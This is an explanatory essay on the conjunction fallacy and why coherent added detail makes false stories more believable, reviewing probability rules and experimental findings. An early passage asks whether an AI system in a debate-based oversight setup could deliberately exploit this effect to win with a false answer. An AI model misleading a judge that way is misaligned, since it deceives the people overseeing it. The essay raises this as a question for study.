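# The conjunction fallacy and why added detail makes a story more believable

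## Probability, plausibility and what a detail adds

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is true. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman named it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which reported experiments where students, doctors and professional forecasters all made this mistake or one close to it. In ordinary life, people mostly make it when judging stories. Adding a fitting detail often makes a story easier to believe, even though it gives the story one more way to be false.

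Suppose that £600 is missing from the cash box of a small shop, and someone says that the bookkeeper took it. Someone else says that the bookkeeper was two months behind on the rent, had a copy of the key, stayed late on Thursday after the owner had gone home, took the money, and paid the landlord on Friday morning. Both accounts are false, because the owner had banked the cash on Wednesday and forgotten about it. But the second sounds much more like something that happened, and a listener who doubted the first may well believe it, although it makes the same claim and adds several others.

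Why does the longer version seem more likely, and could someone exploit this deliberately, such as an AI system arguing for a false answer? The second question matters for debate, a method of supervising AI that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks the winner. The method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) still describes as fundamental to it.

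Part of the difficulty is that "plausible" has many meanings. Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, found twelve in writing on legal evidence. Some writers call a claim plausible if it is merely possible, others if it is more likely than not, if it is more likely than any rival, or if it would lead one to expect the evidence at hand. Dahlman could restate all twelve meanings in terms of probability. The conjunction fallacy calls for a psychological sense, in which plausibility is how believable an account seems to the person judging it, whatever its chances of being true. This sense has to stay separate from probability, because otherwise there would be no fallacy to explain.

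Coherence is how well the parts of a story fit and explain one another. (Statisticians use the word differently, for beliefs that obey the laws of probability.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this fit with three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns the type of gun that the robber used, and John paid a large sum into the bank the next day. No two of these logically imply the third, but under normal circumstances any two make the third more likely. The bookkeeper's story fits together in the same way. The debt supplies a motive, the key supplies a means, and the payment to the landlord explains where the money went.

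Kahneman (2011) remarked in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the unwary easily confuse coherence, plausibility and probability. Yet in one of his examples, people correctly judge that Mark is more likely to have hair than to have blond hair. "Blond" makes the claim more specific without making it a better story. So an added detail misleads people only if it fits. Tversky and Kahneman explained the fallacy by representativeness, the match between an outcome and one's mental picture of the person or process behind it.

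### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true, such as "A and B". The conjunction rule says that a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Counting shows that two claims together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Suppose 1,000 shops are missing cash, all alike in everything known about the case, and the bookkeeper took the money in 300 of them. The shops where the bookkeeper took the money and was also behind on the rent must be among those 300. There might be 12 of them, or 285, or all 300, but no more. Dividing the counts by 1,000 turns them into probabilities.

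Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conjunction Fallacy*, makes the same argument with 100,000 people who all fit one description, and concludes that the group with the extra attribute will always be smaller. A reader commented that this is slightly wrong, because the two groups can be the same size. They would be if every thieving bookkeeper were behind on the rent. Adding a detail therefore never makes a description more probable, but it doesn't always make it less probable.

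Nothing in the proof depends on there being 1,000 real shops, or on the cases being equally likely. Any claim B splits into two parts that cannot both be true, so that

P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A)

and since the last term cannot be negative, P(B and A) cannot exceed P(B). This works for one-off events as well as for repeated ones. It also works, as Tversky and Kahneman stress, whether or not A and B are independent (two claims are independent if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged). They add that the rule survives in several rivals to standard probability theory, including belief functions and possibility theory, so moving to one of those is no way out.

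Each detail added to a description is another conjunct. LibreTexts' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, a chapter of an open textbook, illustrates this with an unsurprising case, the toss of an American quarter. The probability of heads is one half. The probability of heads with Washington's profile facing roughly north is lower, and it is minuscule for any exact compass bearing named in advance.

### What each detail costs

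The conjunction rule gives only a ceiling. The exact figure comes from the multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where "P(B given A)" is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. In the shops, the bookkeeper took the money in 300 cases out of 1,000, and was behind on the rent in 285 of those 300. That makes 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. With more details one goes on multiplying, and each new factor is the probability of the latest detail given everything before it.

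In the first case, a storyteller adds five details that have nothing to do with the theft or with each other, such as that it rained that afternoon or that the bookkeeper had driven to work. If each detail has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Adding them to the accusation therefore lowers the story's probability from 0.30 to about 0.10.

The five details of the original story fit much better. Say that each of them is 0.95 probable given the theft and the details already told. Now the product is about 0.77, and the whole story has a probability of 0.3 × 0.77, or 0.23. (This is generous. Plenty of people who steal from a cash box are not in debt, and few of them copied the key beforehand.)

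Coherence therefore makes a story more probable, here 0.23 rather than 0.10, by bringing each factor closer to 1. But no factor can exceed 1, so adding a detail can never raise the story's probability, however well the detail fits. A detail with a factor of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged, because the rest of the story already made that detail certain.

The opposite mistake is to multiply the separate probabilities of the details, and people who have just learned the conjunction rule are probably the most likely to make it. Suppose that each of the five fitting details has a probability of only 0.4 by itself. Multiplying these figures gives 0.01 for the five details and 0.003 for the theft and the details together, for which the right answer is 0.23. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how this method can make almost anything look improbable, including things that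 go on to happen. One of its examples is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the delegates needed for nomination. A forecaster judging a late stage has to assume that Trump has already come through all the earlier ones, in which case he is a stronger candidate.

Comparing 0.003 with 0.23 is one way to measure coherence. A measure from philosophy, proposed by Shogenji, divides the probability that several claims are all true by the product of their separate probabilities. Unrelated claims score 1. The bookkeeper's story scores about 75, so it is very coherent, but it is still more than three times as likely to be false as true.

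### The story, the outcome given the story, and the bare conclusion

When someone hears the long version and then asks how likely it is that the bookkeeper did it, they could be asking any of three things. To put numbers on them, we also assume that the bookkeeper took the money in nine out of ten cases where all five details are true.

| What is being judged | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The whole story: the theft and all five details | 0.23 |
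| The outcome given the rest of the story: the theft, if the five details are true | 0.90 |
| The bare conclusion: the theft, with or without those details | 0.30 |

The 0.90 is a valid figure, but it is relevant only once the five details have been established. It is also the easiest of the three to come up with. Tversky and Kahneman note that people more naturally judge how likely an effect is, assuming its cause, than how likely the cause and effect are together. They suspect that the higher figure raises estimates of the joint probability even among people who have not substituted one question for the other.

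The bare conclusion is always at least as probable as any story that contains it, because it takes in all of those stories. Perhaps the bookkeeper stole out of spite, or on Tuesday, or with the owner's own key. Writing A for the five details and B for the theft:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

On the figures above, the probability that all five details are true is 0.26. The theft has a probability of 0.90 if they are all true and about 0.09 if at least one is false, so its overall probability is 0.26 × 0.90 + 0.74 × 0.09, which is 0.30 again. According to the wiki entry *Burdensome details*, every detail in an account needs evidence to establish it, while the details that the speaker makes no claim about "can be summed over".

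Confusing these quantities can do harm. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, discuss a case that Mostyn, an English judge, tried in 2014. A nurse believed that someone had turned off a seriously ill girl's oxygen supply. The parties agreed that there were three possibilities: the nurse was mistaken and the supply had stayed on, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the girl's mother had turned it off deliberately. Counsel for the local authority wanted the judge to decide first whether the supply had been turned off, and then who had done it. As an example, Mostyn supposed that the probability that it had been turned off was 0.55, and that, if it had been, the odds were 60 to 40 that the student nurse had done it rather than the mother. English civil courts treat a fact as certain once they find it more likely than not. Deciding in two stages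 would therefore have turned the 0.55 into 1, and the 0.6 would have been enough for a finding that the student nurse had done it.

The probability that the student nurse touched the supply is 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, and the probability that the mother did is 0.22. The most likely of the three possibilities, at 0.45, is that nobody did. The Court of Appeal has since discouraged trial judges from reasoning about past events in percentages. Hunt and Mostyn wrote their article partly to answer that ruling, so it is a judge's defence of his own method. The arithmetic still seems hard to fault, because a 60% chance that depends on a 55% chance is a 33% chance.

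### Asserted details and checked evidence

Details can still be useful, but it matters whether somebody has checked them or the speaker has only stated them.

Suppose the owner looks at the landlord's books and finds that the bookkeeper really was behind on the rent. Of the 1,000 shops, that was true in 285 of the 300 where the bookkeeper took the money. Suppose it was also true in 115 of the other 700. The owner can now rule out every shop where the rent was paid up, which leaves 400. The bookkeeper is guilty in 285 of these, so the probability of the theft has risen from 0.30 to 0.71. The conjunction rule still holds. Because the arrears are now certain, "The bookkeeper took the money and was behind on the rent" is exactly as probable as "the bookkeeper took the money".

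Confirming a detail does not always make a story more probable. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely under that claim than under the alternative. Dahlman gives the example of a woman who has been killed and whose clothes carry DNA matching her husband's. One would expect to find this whether he or somebody else killed her, so the finding fits the story of his guilt without making it more probable.

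Now suppose that nobody opens the landlord's books and the accuser merely says that the bookkeeper was behind on the rent. The sentence is the same, but the owner cannot use it to set aside any shops. The accuser has only made a bigger claim, whose probability is 0.285 instead of 0.30. Tversky and Kahneman describe an attorney who fills in guesses about unknown facts, such as the motive. The guesses may strengthen the case by making it more coherent, but they can only lower its probability.

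The fact that someone reports a detail can itself be evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the dispute over this with a bird called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together poorly, so one might suspect that Jane or Carl is wrong. Then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both could be right. The philosophers Klein and Warfield argued in 1994, from examples of this kind, that coherence is no guide to truth, because the three claims are more coherent than the first two but less probable. Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this leaves out the evidence of the reports themselves. Given all three reports, the three claims together can be more probable than the first two were given only the first two reports. This is consistent with the conjunction rule, which compares claims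 on the same evidence, because Rick's report adds new evidence.

How far this helps a storyteller depends on whether each report carries any weight on its own. Olsson also proved that if independent reports of the same thing each carry no weight, their agreement carries none either. A report has weight only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Jane, Carl and Rick may well meet that condition, and they are three separate sources, whereas the accuser in the shop is one source who can choose all five details for how well they fit. If the accuser would have told the same story about an innocent bookkeeper, hearing it leaves the probability of the theft at 0.30.

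## The experiments in which added detail raised judged probability

Most people don't follow the arithmetic, so they give the accuser credit for unchecked details. Tversky and Kahneman first found this with separate groups, each of which judged only one of two claims. They assumed that anyone who saw both claims together would notice that one included the other. When they tested that assumption in their 1983 experiments, they found to their "increasing surprise" that it was mostly wrong.

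### Linda and Bill

The best-known problem describes a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Three of the eight statements that follow are that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The other five are filler, such as that she is a psychiatric social worker. A companion problem describes Bill, who is 34, intelligent but unimaginative and generally lifeless, and who was good at mathematics in school but poor at the humanities. The statements about him include that he is an accountant, that he plays jazz for a hobby, and that he is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby.

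Tversky and Kahneman wrote the sketches so that Linda would resemble a feminist but not a bank teller, and Bill an accountant but not a jazz player. To check, they asked 88 undergraduates how closely each person resembled the typical member of each class. For Linda, 85% ranked feminist first, feminist bank teller next and bank teller last, and 87% gave the matching order for Bill. These similarity rankings involve no mistake, because two things become more alike when they gain a shared feature, and a feminist bank teller has more in common with Linda than a bank teller about whom we know nothing else.

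In the main study, other people ranked all eight statements for either Linda or Bill by probability, which Tversky and Kahneman call a direct test. They then received the other problem as an indirect test, with a list that contained either the conjunction or its separate parts, but not both. Tversky and Kahneman call a violation in a direct test a conjunction fallacy, because the same person has ranked "A and B" above B. They call a violation in an indirect test a conjunction error, because it appears only when the groups are compared.

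They recruited people with three levels of statistical training. These are the percentages who committed the fallacy in the direct test:

| Group | Training in statistics | Bill | Linda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates | None | 92% | 89% |
| Graduate students in psychology and education, and medical students | One or more courses | 86% | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science | Several advanced courses | 83% | 85% |

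The overall rate was 88%, and neither training nor seeing the two claims in one list made a real difference. Among the undergraduates, the average rank (1 being the most probable) was 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller in both the direct and indirect tests.

The average probability rankings were also nearly identical to the average resemblance rankings, with a correlation of 0.96 for Bill and 0.98 for Linda, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that people judged probability largely by resemblance, though it is weaker evidence about any one person because the correlations compare group averages over only eight statements.

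To test whether people had lost track of the two claims in a long list, Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates the sketch of Linda with only two options, bank teller and feminist bank teller, and asked which was more probable. Eighty-five percent chose feminist bank teller. Other versions of the question lowered the rate, some by a lot. The effect depended on the sketch. When the problem described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the conjunction below both of its parts.

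### Physicians

Tversky and Kahneman gave similar problems to 103 specialists in internal medicine in the Boston area. Unlike students judging a stranger from a short sketch, the doctors could draw on extensive knowledge of which symptoms occur together. In one problem, a 55-year-old woman has a blood clot in the lung ten days after a gallbladder operation, and the doctors ranked six entries by how likely she was to experience them. One entry was partial paralysis, which is very unusual with such a clot. Another was partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical symptom.

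Over five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the pair of symptoms as more probable than the unusual symptom alone, with a range of 73% to 100%. The instructions told them that the patient could have more than one of the conditions, and 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a question about this said they had read the entries that way. Few of them, then, probably took "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis alone, a reading that would have made their ranking reasonable.

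Tversky and Kahneman also showed another 24 physicians, mostly residents at Stanford Hospital, the fallacies in their answers. The physicians did not defend these answers, though a few referred to "the nature of clinical experience". Most seemed surprised and dismayed to have made such an elementary mistake.

Other doctors have been less ready to concede the error. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, Msaouel, Kappos and colleagues (2014) asked 153 residents in Athens about an obese office worker with chest pain and a family history of heart disease. Only 48 ranked Huntington's disease, a rare inherited brain disorder, as more likely than Huntington's disease combined with coronary artery disease. While pretesting the questionnaire, the researchers discussed the problem at length with four residents who had got it wrong, and all four were very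 reluctant to accept the mathematical reading. Four residents is a small sample, but the Stanford discussion is not strong evidence either, because a doctor in a room with colleagues and two experts on judgment may find it easier to agree than to argue.

Both of these studies pair a typical symptom or disease with an atypical one. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, did not include an atypical event. They surveyed 215 American obstetricians and lung specialists about outcomes that take two steps. For example, when a baby is coming brow first, a vaginal delivery requires the baby to move into a better position and the delivery to succeed from there. Seventy-eight percent of the doctors judged the whole sequence at least as probable as one of its steps. This figure includes many ties, which the usual definition of the fallacy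 excludes, so it is not comparable with the 91%. Only one doctor gave an overall probability equal to the product of the two steps' probabilities. Arkes and colleagues doubt that resemblance can explain these answers, because neither step is atypical for the patient.

Some doctors judge a conjunction more probable than either of its parts, which is called a double conjunction fallacy. In *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians' Probability Judgment*, Crupi, Elia and colleagues (2018) reported a significant number of these in judgments about diagnosis and prognosis. About 12% of the doctors in the survey by Arkes and colleagues also committed the double fallacy.

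### Details added to events

Linda's feminism is a detail about what she is like. Details in a story more often explain why something happened, as the unpaid rent did in the bookkeeper's case. Tversky and Kahneman therefore wrote a second set of problems in which the added detail is a possible cause or motive for the event.

In most of these experiments, Tversky and Kahneman had one group judge the bare event and another judge the event with its added detail. They thought this was closer to everyday reasoning, because a physician, judge or political analyst usually has one account to consider and nothing to prompt a comparison with a shorter version. Knowing the conjunction rule is then not much help, since avoiding the error would mean checking every event for a more specific version that would have seemed more likely, and nobody has time for that. But because each person judged only one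 version, no individual broke the rule. The evidence is a difference between two group averages, which doesn't show how many people would have contradicted themselves.

One problem describes John P., a meek and somewhat secretive man of 42 with a wife and two children. He owns an import-export company in New York, travels often to Europe and the Far East, and has a conviction for smuggling precious stones and metals, including uranium. The police are investigating him. Tversky and Kahneman asked 171 students to rank four possible conclusions of the investigation by probability. The first three were that he is a child molester, that he is involved in espionage and sells secret documents, and that he is a drug addict. The fourth was that he killed one of his employees, and half of the students saw a version that added a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police.

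Mr P. might have killed an employee for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence, so the version with the motive covers fewer possibilities. Students still ranked it as likelier on average, at 2.90 against 3.17 in a list of four. That difference is only about a quarter of a place, but the effect was more striking when the killing was compared with one of the fixed items. Only 23% of the students thought it likelier that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict, but 50% did when the motive was added.

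Tversky and Kahneman report the same pattern in other problems of this type but don't give the numbers. In their experience, a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind as soon as one hears about the act. Saying that the bookkeeper stole for money doesn't make an accusation more believable, because everyone already assumes that thieves want money. Mentioning two months of unpaid rent can, because the owner would not have thought of that motive.

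An added detail can also make a story seem more likely without explaining the rest of it. In another problem, about a policeman with a violent streak, people rated it more likely that he was involved in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect than that he was involved in the heroin trade. The assault fits his violent character but gives him no reason to deal in heroin.

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in 1983, on a nine-point scale running from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

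| Event in 1983 | Added detail | Who judged | Event alone | Event with detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes it | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

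The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that keeps a few answers of "50%" from outweighing many answers of "0.1%". In all three problems, the average was higher for the longer description, and the differences were statistically significant.

The result for the diplomatic break is the most impressive, because the judges were professional forecasters answering the kind of question they dealt with at work. They rated the break with an invasion more than three times as likely as the break alone. The true inconsistency is larger, because the two countries could have broken off relations over something other than Poland. If half of all possible breaks had other causes, the probability of a break should have been twice 0.47%, or 0.94%, which is almost seven times the first group's estimate.

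The effect was weaker for oil. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption will think of higher prices unprompted, so mentioning them adds less. This agrees with their point about obvious motives, but they offer it as speculation, and their flood result gives it little support. The effect for the flood was proportionally even smaller than for oil, though an earthquake is surely not the first thing people think of when they hear of a flood.

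In a tennis problem, 93 people saw both the shorter and the more detailed version. Björn Borg had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, and they ranked the likelihood of possible outcomes if he reached the 1981 final. Of the group, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Adding the win made the outcome more specific, but also more typical of Borg.

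### Bouncing balls, poker chips and children

The path of a falling ball seems to leave less room for a good story than a stereotype or a political scenario does, and some philosophers and psychologists have argued that people should not commit the conjunction fallacy when predicting it. According to one popular theory, people predict physical events by running many slightly different simulations in their heads and counting the results. As with the shops, someone who did this could never commit the fallacy.

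Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, tested this with short animations. In one, a pink sphere drops towards a hole in a grassy field while a cannonball flies across the scene, and the clip stops after about 0.7 seconds, before the two can meet. Participants gave the percentage chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. After several unrelated clips, they saw the same scene again (half the time as a mirror image) and gave the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. Each person therefore judged both claims without realising it. When the researchers questioned participants afterwards, nobody mentioned the repeated clips unprompted.

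In the first experiment, 60 people judged eight such scenes. Their average estimate was 44.7% for the collision and the landing together and 37.4% for the landing alone, and 72% of them gave the conjunction a higher average rating. The second experiment, with 180 people, used three wordings of the question, including one with the phrase "both will happen". The wording made no difference. In the third, 100 people saw new kinds of scene, and the effect appeared in all of them. For example, when shown a still picture of a tower of blocks, people thought it more likely that a certain block was heavy and the tower would stay standing (44.8%) than that the tower would stay standing (40.0%).

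These gaps are modest, between about 4 and 10 percentage points, but they are hard to attribute to stereotypes. In most of the scenes, the added event supplies a cause for the outcome, much as the earthquake does in the flood problem. A collision, for example, gives the sphere a reason to miss the hole. This explanation fits the tower scene less well, because the added detail there is the weight of a block.

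Conjunction errors may not all have the same source. Ludwin-Peery (2020), in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, compared the size of people's errors on social, physical, medical and gambling problems. Errors correlated within some clusters of problems, but no relationship held across all the problems. Errors on physics problems did not correlate with errors on the Linda problem.

Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, ran three studies with 288 adults, all psychology students at one university, and 219 children aged 4 to 11. One task had no story. A single player wins by drawing a green poker chip from a bag in which a quarter of the chips are green. The opposing team has two players, who must both draw green. One draws from a bag with the same mix as the single player's, and the other from a bag in which three quarters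 of the chips are green. The single player's chance is 0.25 and the team's is about 0.19, but between 55% and 72% of the adults rated the team's chance higher. When the single player had the bag with three quarters green chips, only 20% to 31% made that mistake. A likely component can therefore make a conjunction seem more probable than it is, even when people are given all the numbers. Both younger and older children did about as well as if they had guessed, whatever was in the bags.

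The same adults rated Linda, Bill and similar characters on a scale from 0 to 100. For Linda, the fallacy rate was 37% in the first study, 45% in the second and 67% in the third. Marshall and Meins used the same rating method each time and can't explain the variation. The 67% is also about what random ratings would produce, because they counted a fallacy whenever someone rated the conjunction above at least one of its two parts.

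Random answers can't explain why descriptions raised the fallacy rate in the second study. In that study, 130 adults gave ratings twice, first knowing only the character's name and then after reading the description. The fallacy rate rose from 19% to 45% for Linda and from 19% to 40% for Bill. Children of 10 and 11 showed a similar rise after hearing a story about a day in each character's life, from between 58% and 67%, depending on the character, to between 76% and 94%. One of their problems was about a boy called Jack, who might tell his class that he plays sports, that he likes vegetables, or both. The story made little difference to children of 4 and 5. Marshall and Meins take this as a sign that people acquire the habit of judging by resemblance as they learn what kinds of people there are.

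The effect has limits. *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, a conference abstract, describes two experiments. In one, 41 people learned rules about abstract visual features from a continuous stream. They learned what the features were typical of, but rarely rated a combination of features above a single feature.

### How common the mistake is

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the mistake, so, as they acknowledge, these percentages are not unbiased estimates of how often people make it in ordinary life. The Linda problem, for example, does not show that 85% of people can't tell a part from a whole.

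Later research has only partly filled this gap. Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, reviewed 4,080 articles published up to 2016 that cite the 1983 paper. Only 272 contained experiments on probability estimates, and only 37 reported the estimates for A, for B and for the two together. Many of the others gave just the percentage of people who committed the fallacy. Veloz and Sobetska conclude that researchers have mostly tested whether the fallacy exists under various conditions and have treated its frequency and size as secondary. Almost none of their 416 sets of estimates are for events with a probability below 0.1, a range that includes the flood, the diplomatic break and most of the disasters that people write scenarios about.

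Reported rates of the conjunction fallacy vary widely with the problem. According to Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, people commit the fallacy at least 80% of the time for some events and very rarely for others. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) puts the rate at between 10% and 50% in experiments designed to rule out misreadings of the question, and calls the rates above 80% artificially high. That assessment is not neutral, because the paper's own theory predicts rates of about 50% or lower. Several later results are well above 50%, such as the 67% for Linda in the third study by Marshall and Meins.

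People can badly overrate a detailed story without rating it above one of its parts, so a low fallacy rate would not mean that they judge such stories well. Tversky and Kahneman regard the fallacy as an extreme symptom of a more common tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever is representative or easy to imagine. Arkes and colleagues give the example of a doctor who thinks that each of two independent steps has a probability of 0.70 and that both together have a probability of 0.69. The correct joint probability is 0.49, so the doctor's estimate is 20 percentage points too high, but it is not a conjunction fallacy by the usual definition because it is below 0.70.

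## Whether people err or understand the question differently

These results count as mistakes only if people answered the question the researchers meant to ask. Someone who takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, or takes "probable" to mean "believable", can rank the feminist bank teller higher without breaking any rule of probability.

Tversky and Kahneman had run into this problem in an earlier study, where most people thought a description was more likely to belong to a physical education teacher than to a teacher. Every physical education teacher is a teacher, but people may have used "teacher" in a narrower sense, much as they often say "animal" without meaning insects. Tversky and Kahneman therefore proposed calling an answer a fallacy only if most people who give it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real conceptual error, not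 just a verbal one, and that they should have known better. People who have only misread a question tend to insist that they knew the answer all along.

By that standard the evidence is mixed. Most of the untrained students didn't try to defend their answers to the Linda problem, but one accepted the conjunction rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." The four medical residents in Athens who resisted the mathematical reading would not have met the standard either. A better approach is to reword the question to block a particular misreading and see whether the answers change.

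### "Bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist"

People who see "bank teller" beside "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may assume that the plain bank teller is not a feminist, just as customers who see "coffee" and "coffee with milk" on a menu expect the plain coffee to be black. People who read the options this way are comparing two groups that don't overlap, and someone like Linda may well be more likely to belong to the feminist group.

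People have most reason to read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" when they must choose between the two statements, because a choice between a class and part of that class is odd. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had 119 students rate how likely each statement was on a scale from 1 to 9. Eighty-two percent still rated the feminist bank teller higher, and her average rating was 5.6, compared with 3.5 for the bank teller. This isn't a strong test, since the two statements still appeared together and the contrast could suggest the narrower meaning.

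A more direct test spelled out the broad meaning by saying that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller higher, and only 16% rated her lower. The drop from 82% suggests that the narrow reading explains some of the original answers. It can't easily explain the 57% in this test, although Tversky and Kahneman suspect that many students took "whether or not" as a hint that Linda leaned slightly towards feminism.

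*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviews other researchers' attempts at similar rewordings, which had very uneven results. Messer and Griggs used a phrase much like "whether or not", and the rate fell from 77% to 56%. Macdonald and Gilhooly wrote that Linda "may or may not" be active in the feminist movement and asked what would probably be true of her in ten years, and the rate fell from 75% to 21%. Morier and Borgida added a separate option, a bank teller who is not a feminist, so that nobody would need to read "bank teller" as meaning that. This lowered the rate for the Bill problem from 77% to 49% but hardly changed it for the Linda problem.

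Dulany and Hilton asked people what they had understood. Of 61 participants, 32 had committed the fallacy, and half of those 32 said they had taken "bank teller" in the broad sense, so only 26% of all participants had clearly broken the rule. That figure may be too low, because people explaining an answer they have already given have a reason to pick the reading that makes it look sensible. Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude that between 20% and 50% of people read the statement narrowly, a large share but well below the 80% to 90% who usually get the problem wrong.

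### "Probable" as "believable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves put more weight on the word "probable". In everyday use it can mean plausible, credible or reasonable, and listeners have to work out which meaning the speaker intends. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, they do this by assuming that what the speaker tells them is relevant. But the mathematical answer to the Linda problem follows from the conjunction rule alone, without the description of Linda. People who assume that the experimenter included the description for a reason will therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

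To find out what people take "probability" to mean, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain the task to an imaginary participant who didn't know the German word for probability. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "certainty". Fifteen of the students committed the fallacy, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

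The word is certainly ambiguous, but it is less clear that the ambiguity produced the answers. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", which gives no reason to prefer the feminist bank teller, because if it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is also possible that she is a bank teller.

A second experiment is more persuasive. Students in Salzburg first rated how typical Linda was of each group and then ranked the statements by probability. Because the typicality question had already used the description, and students wouldn't expect to be asked the same thing twice, it became more natural to read "probability" in its mathematical sense. The fallacy rate was 59%, compared with 88% among students who only ranked the probabilities. Among students who thought aloud, the rates were 27% and 82%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer can't explain why thinking aloud made the difference so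 much larger. Not all of the improvement came from good reasoning. Of the 16 students who rated typicality, thought aloud and ranked the feminist bank teller last, only 5 mentioned that one group contains the other, while 7 thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

This dispute affects what we can conclude about stories from the Linda problem. If people take "probable" to mean "believable", they are correctly reporting that a fitting detail makes an account more plausible, and their answers don't show that they confuse plausibility with probability.

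Training in statistics made a difference when people rated only two statements, but not when they ranked all eight. Tversky and Kahneman gave the rating task to 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and 36% committed the fallacy. This result fits both explanations, since the students may have known that the conjunction rule was decisive, or they may have been more likely to interpret "probable" as a technical term.

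### Bets and payments

Asking people to bet avoids the word "probability." When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, compared with 85% when the question was about probability. Still, more than half preferred a bet that could win only if the bet on "bank teller" also won.

That money was imaginary, but in another experiment about half of the 260 students played for real. They imagined a die with four green faces and two red ones, rolled 20 times, and picked one of three sequences. They would win $25 if their sequence came up on successive rolls:

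1. red, green, red, red, red
2. green, red, green, red, red, red
3. green, red, red, red, red, red

The second sequence is the first with an extra green at the start, so the first appears whenever the second does. For any given stretch of rolls, the first has a probability of about 0.8% and the second about 0.5%. But the second has a larger share of greens, so it looks more like the die. Among those playing for real money, 65% chose it, as did 62% of the rest.

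Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that this problem is ambiguous too. As Macdonald pointed out in 1986, people may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds, in any order. On that reading the second option is the best, because the probability of two greens in six rolls is 0.082, while that of one green in five rolls is only 0.041. When Tversky and Kahneman moved the extra green to the end, where it is easier to see that one sequence contains the other, 63% still preferred the longer one. This doesn't answer Macdonald's objection, because the longer sequence still has two greens and four reds. However, the instructions did refer to a sequence appearing on successive rolls, so people would have had to overlook a good deal to read the problem his way.

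Students recognised the valid argument much more often for the die than for Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman set out the case for each die sequence, 76% of 88 students picked the valid argument, that you can win on the first and lose on the second but never the reverse. When they did the same for Linda, 65% of 58 students were more convinced by the argument that she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. A misunderstanding of "bank teller" is unlikely to explain this, because the students had read in the rival argument that some bank tellers are feminists and some are not.

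Economists have tested whether payment makes people more careful. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-statement Linda problem to 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some worked alone, and others could talk it over in pairs or threes before each wrote down an answer. These are the percentages who chose the feminist bank teller:

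| | No reward for being right | $4 for the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

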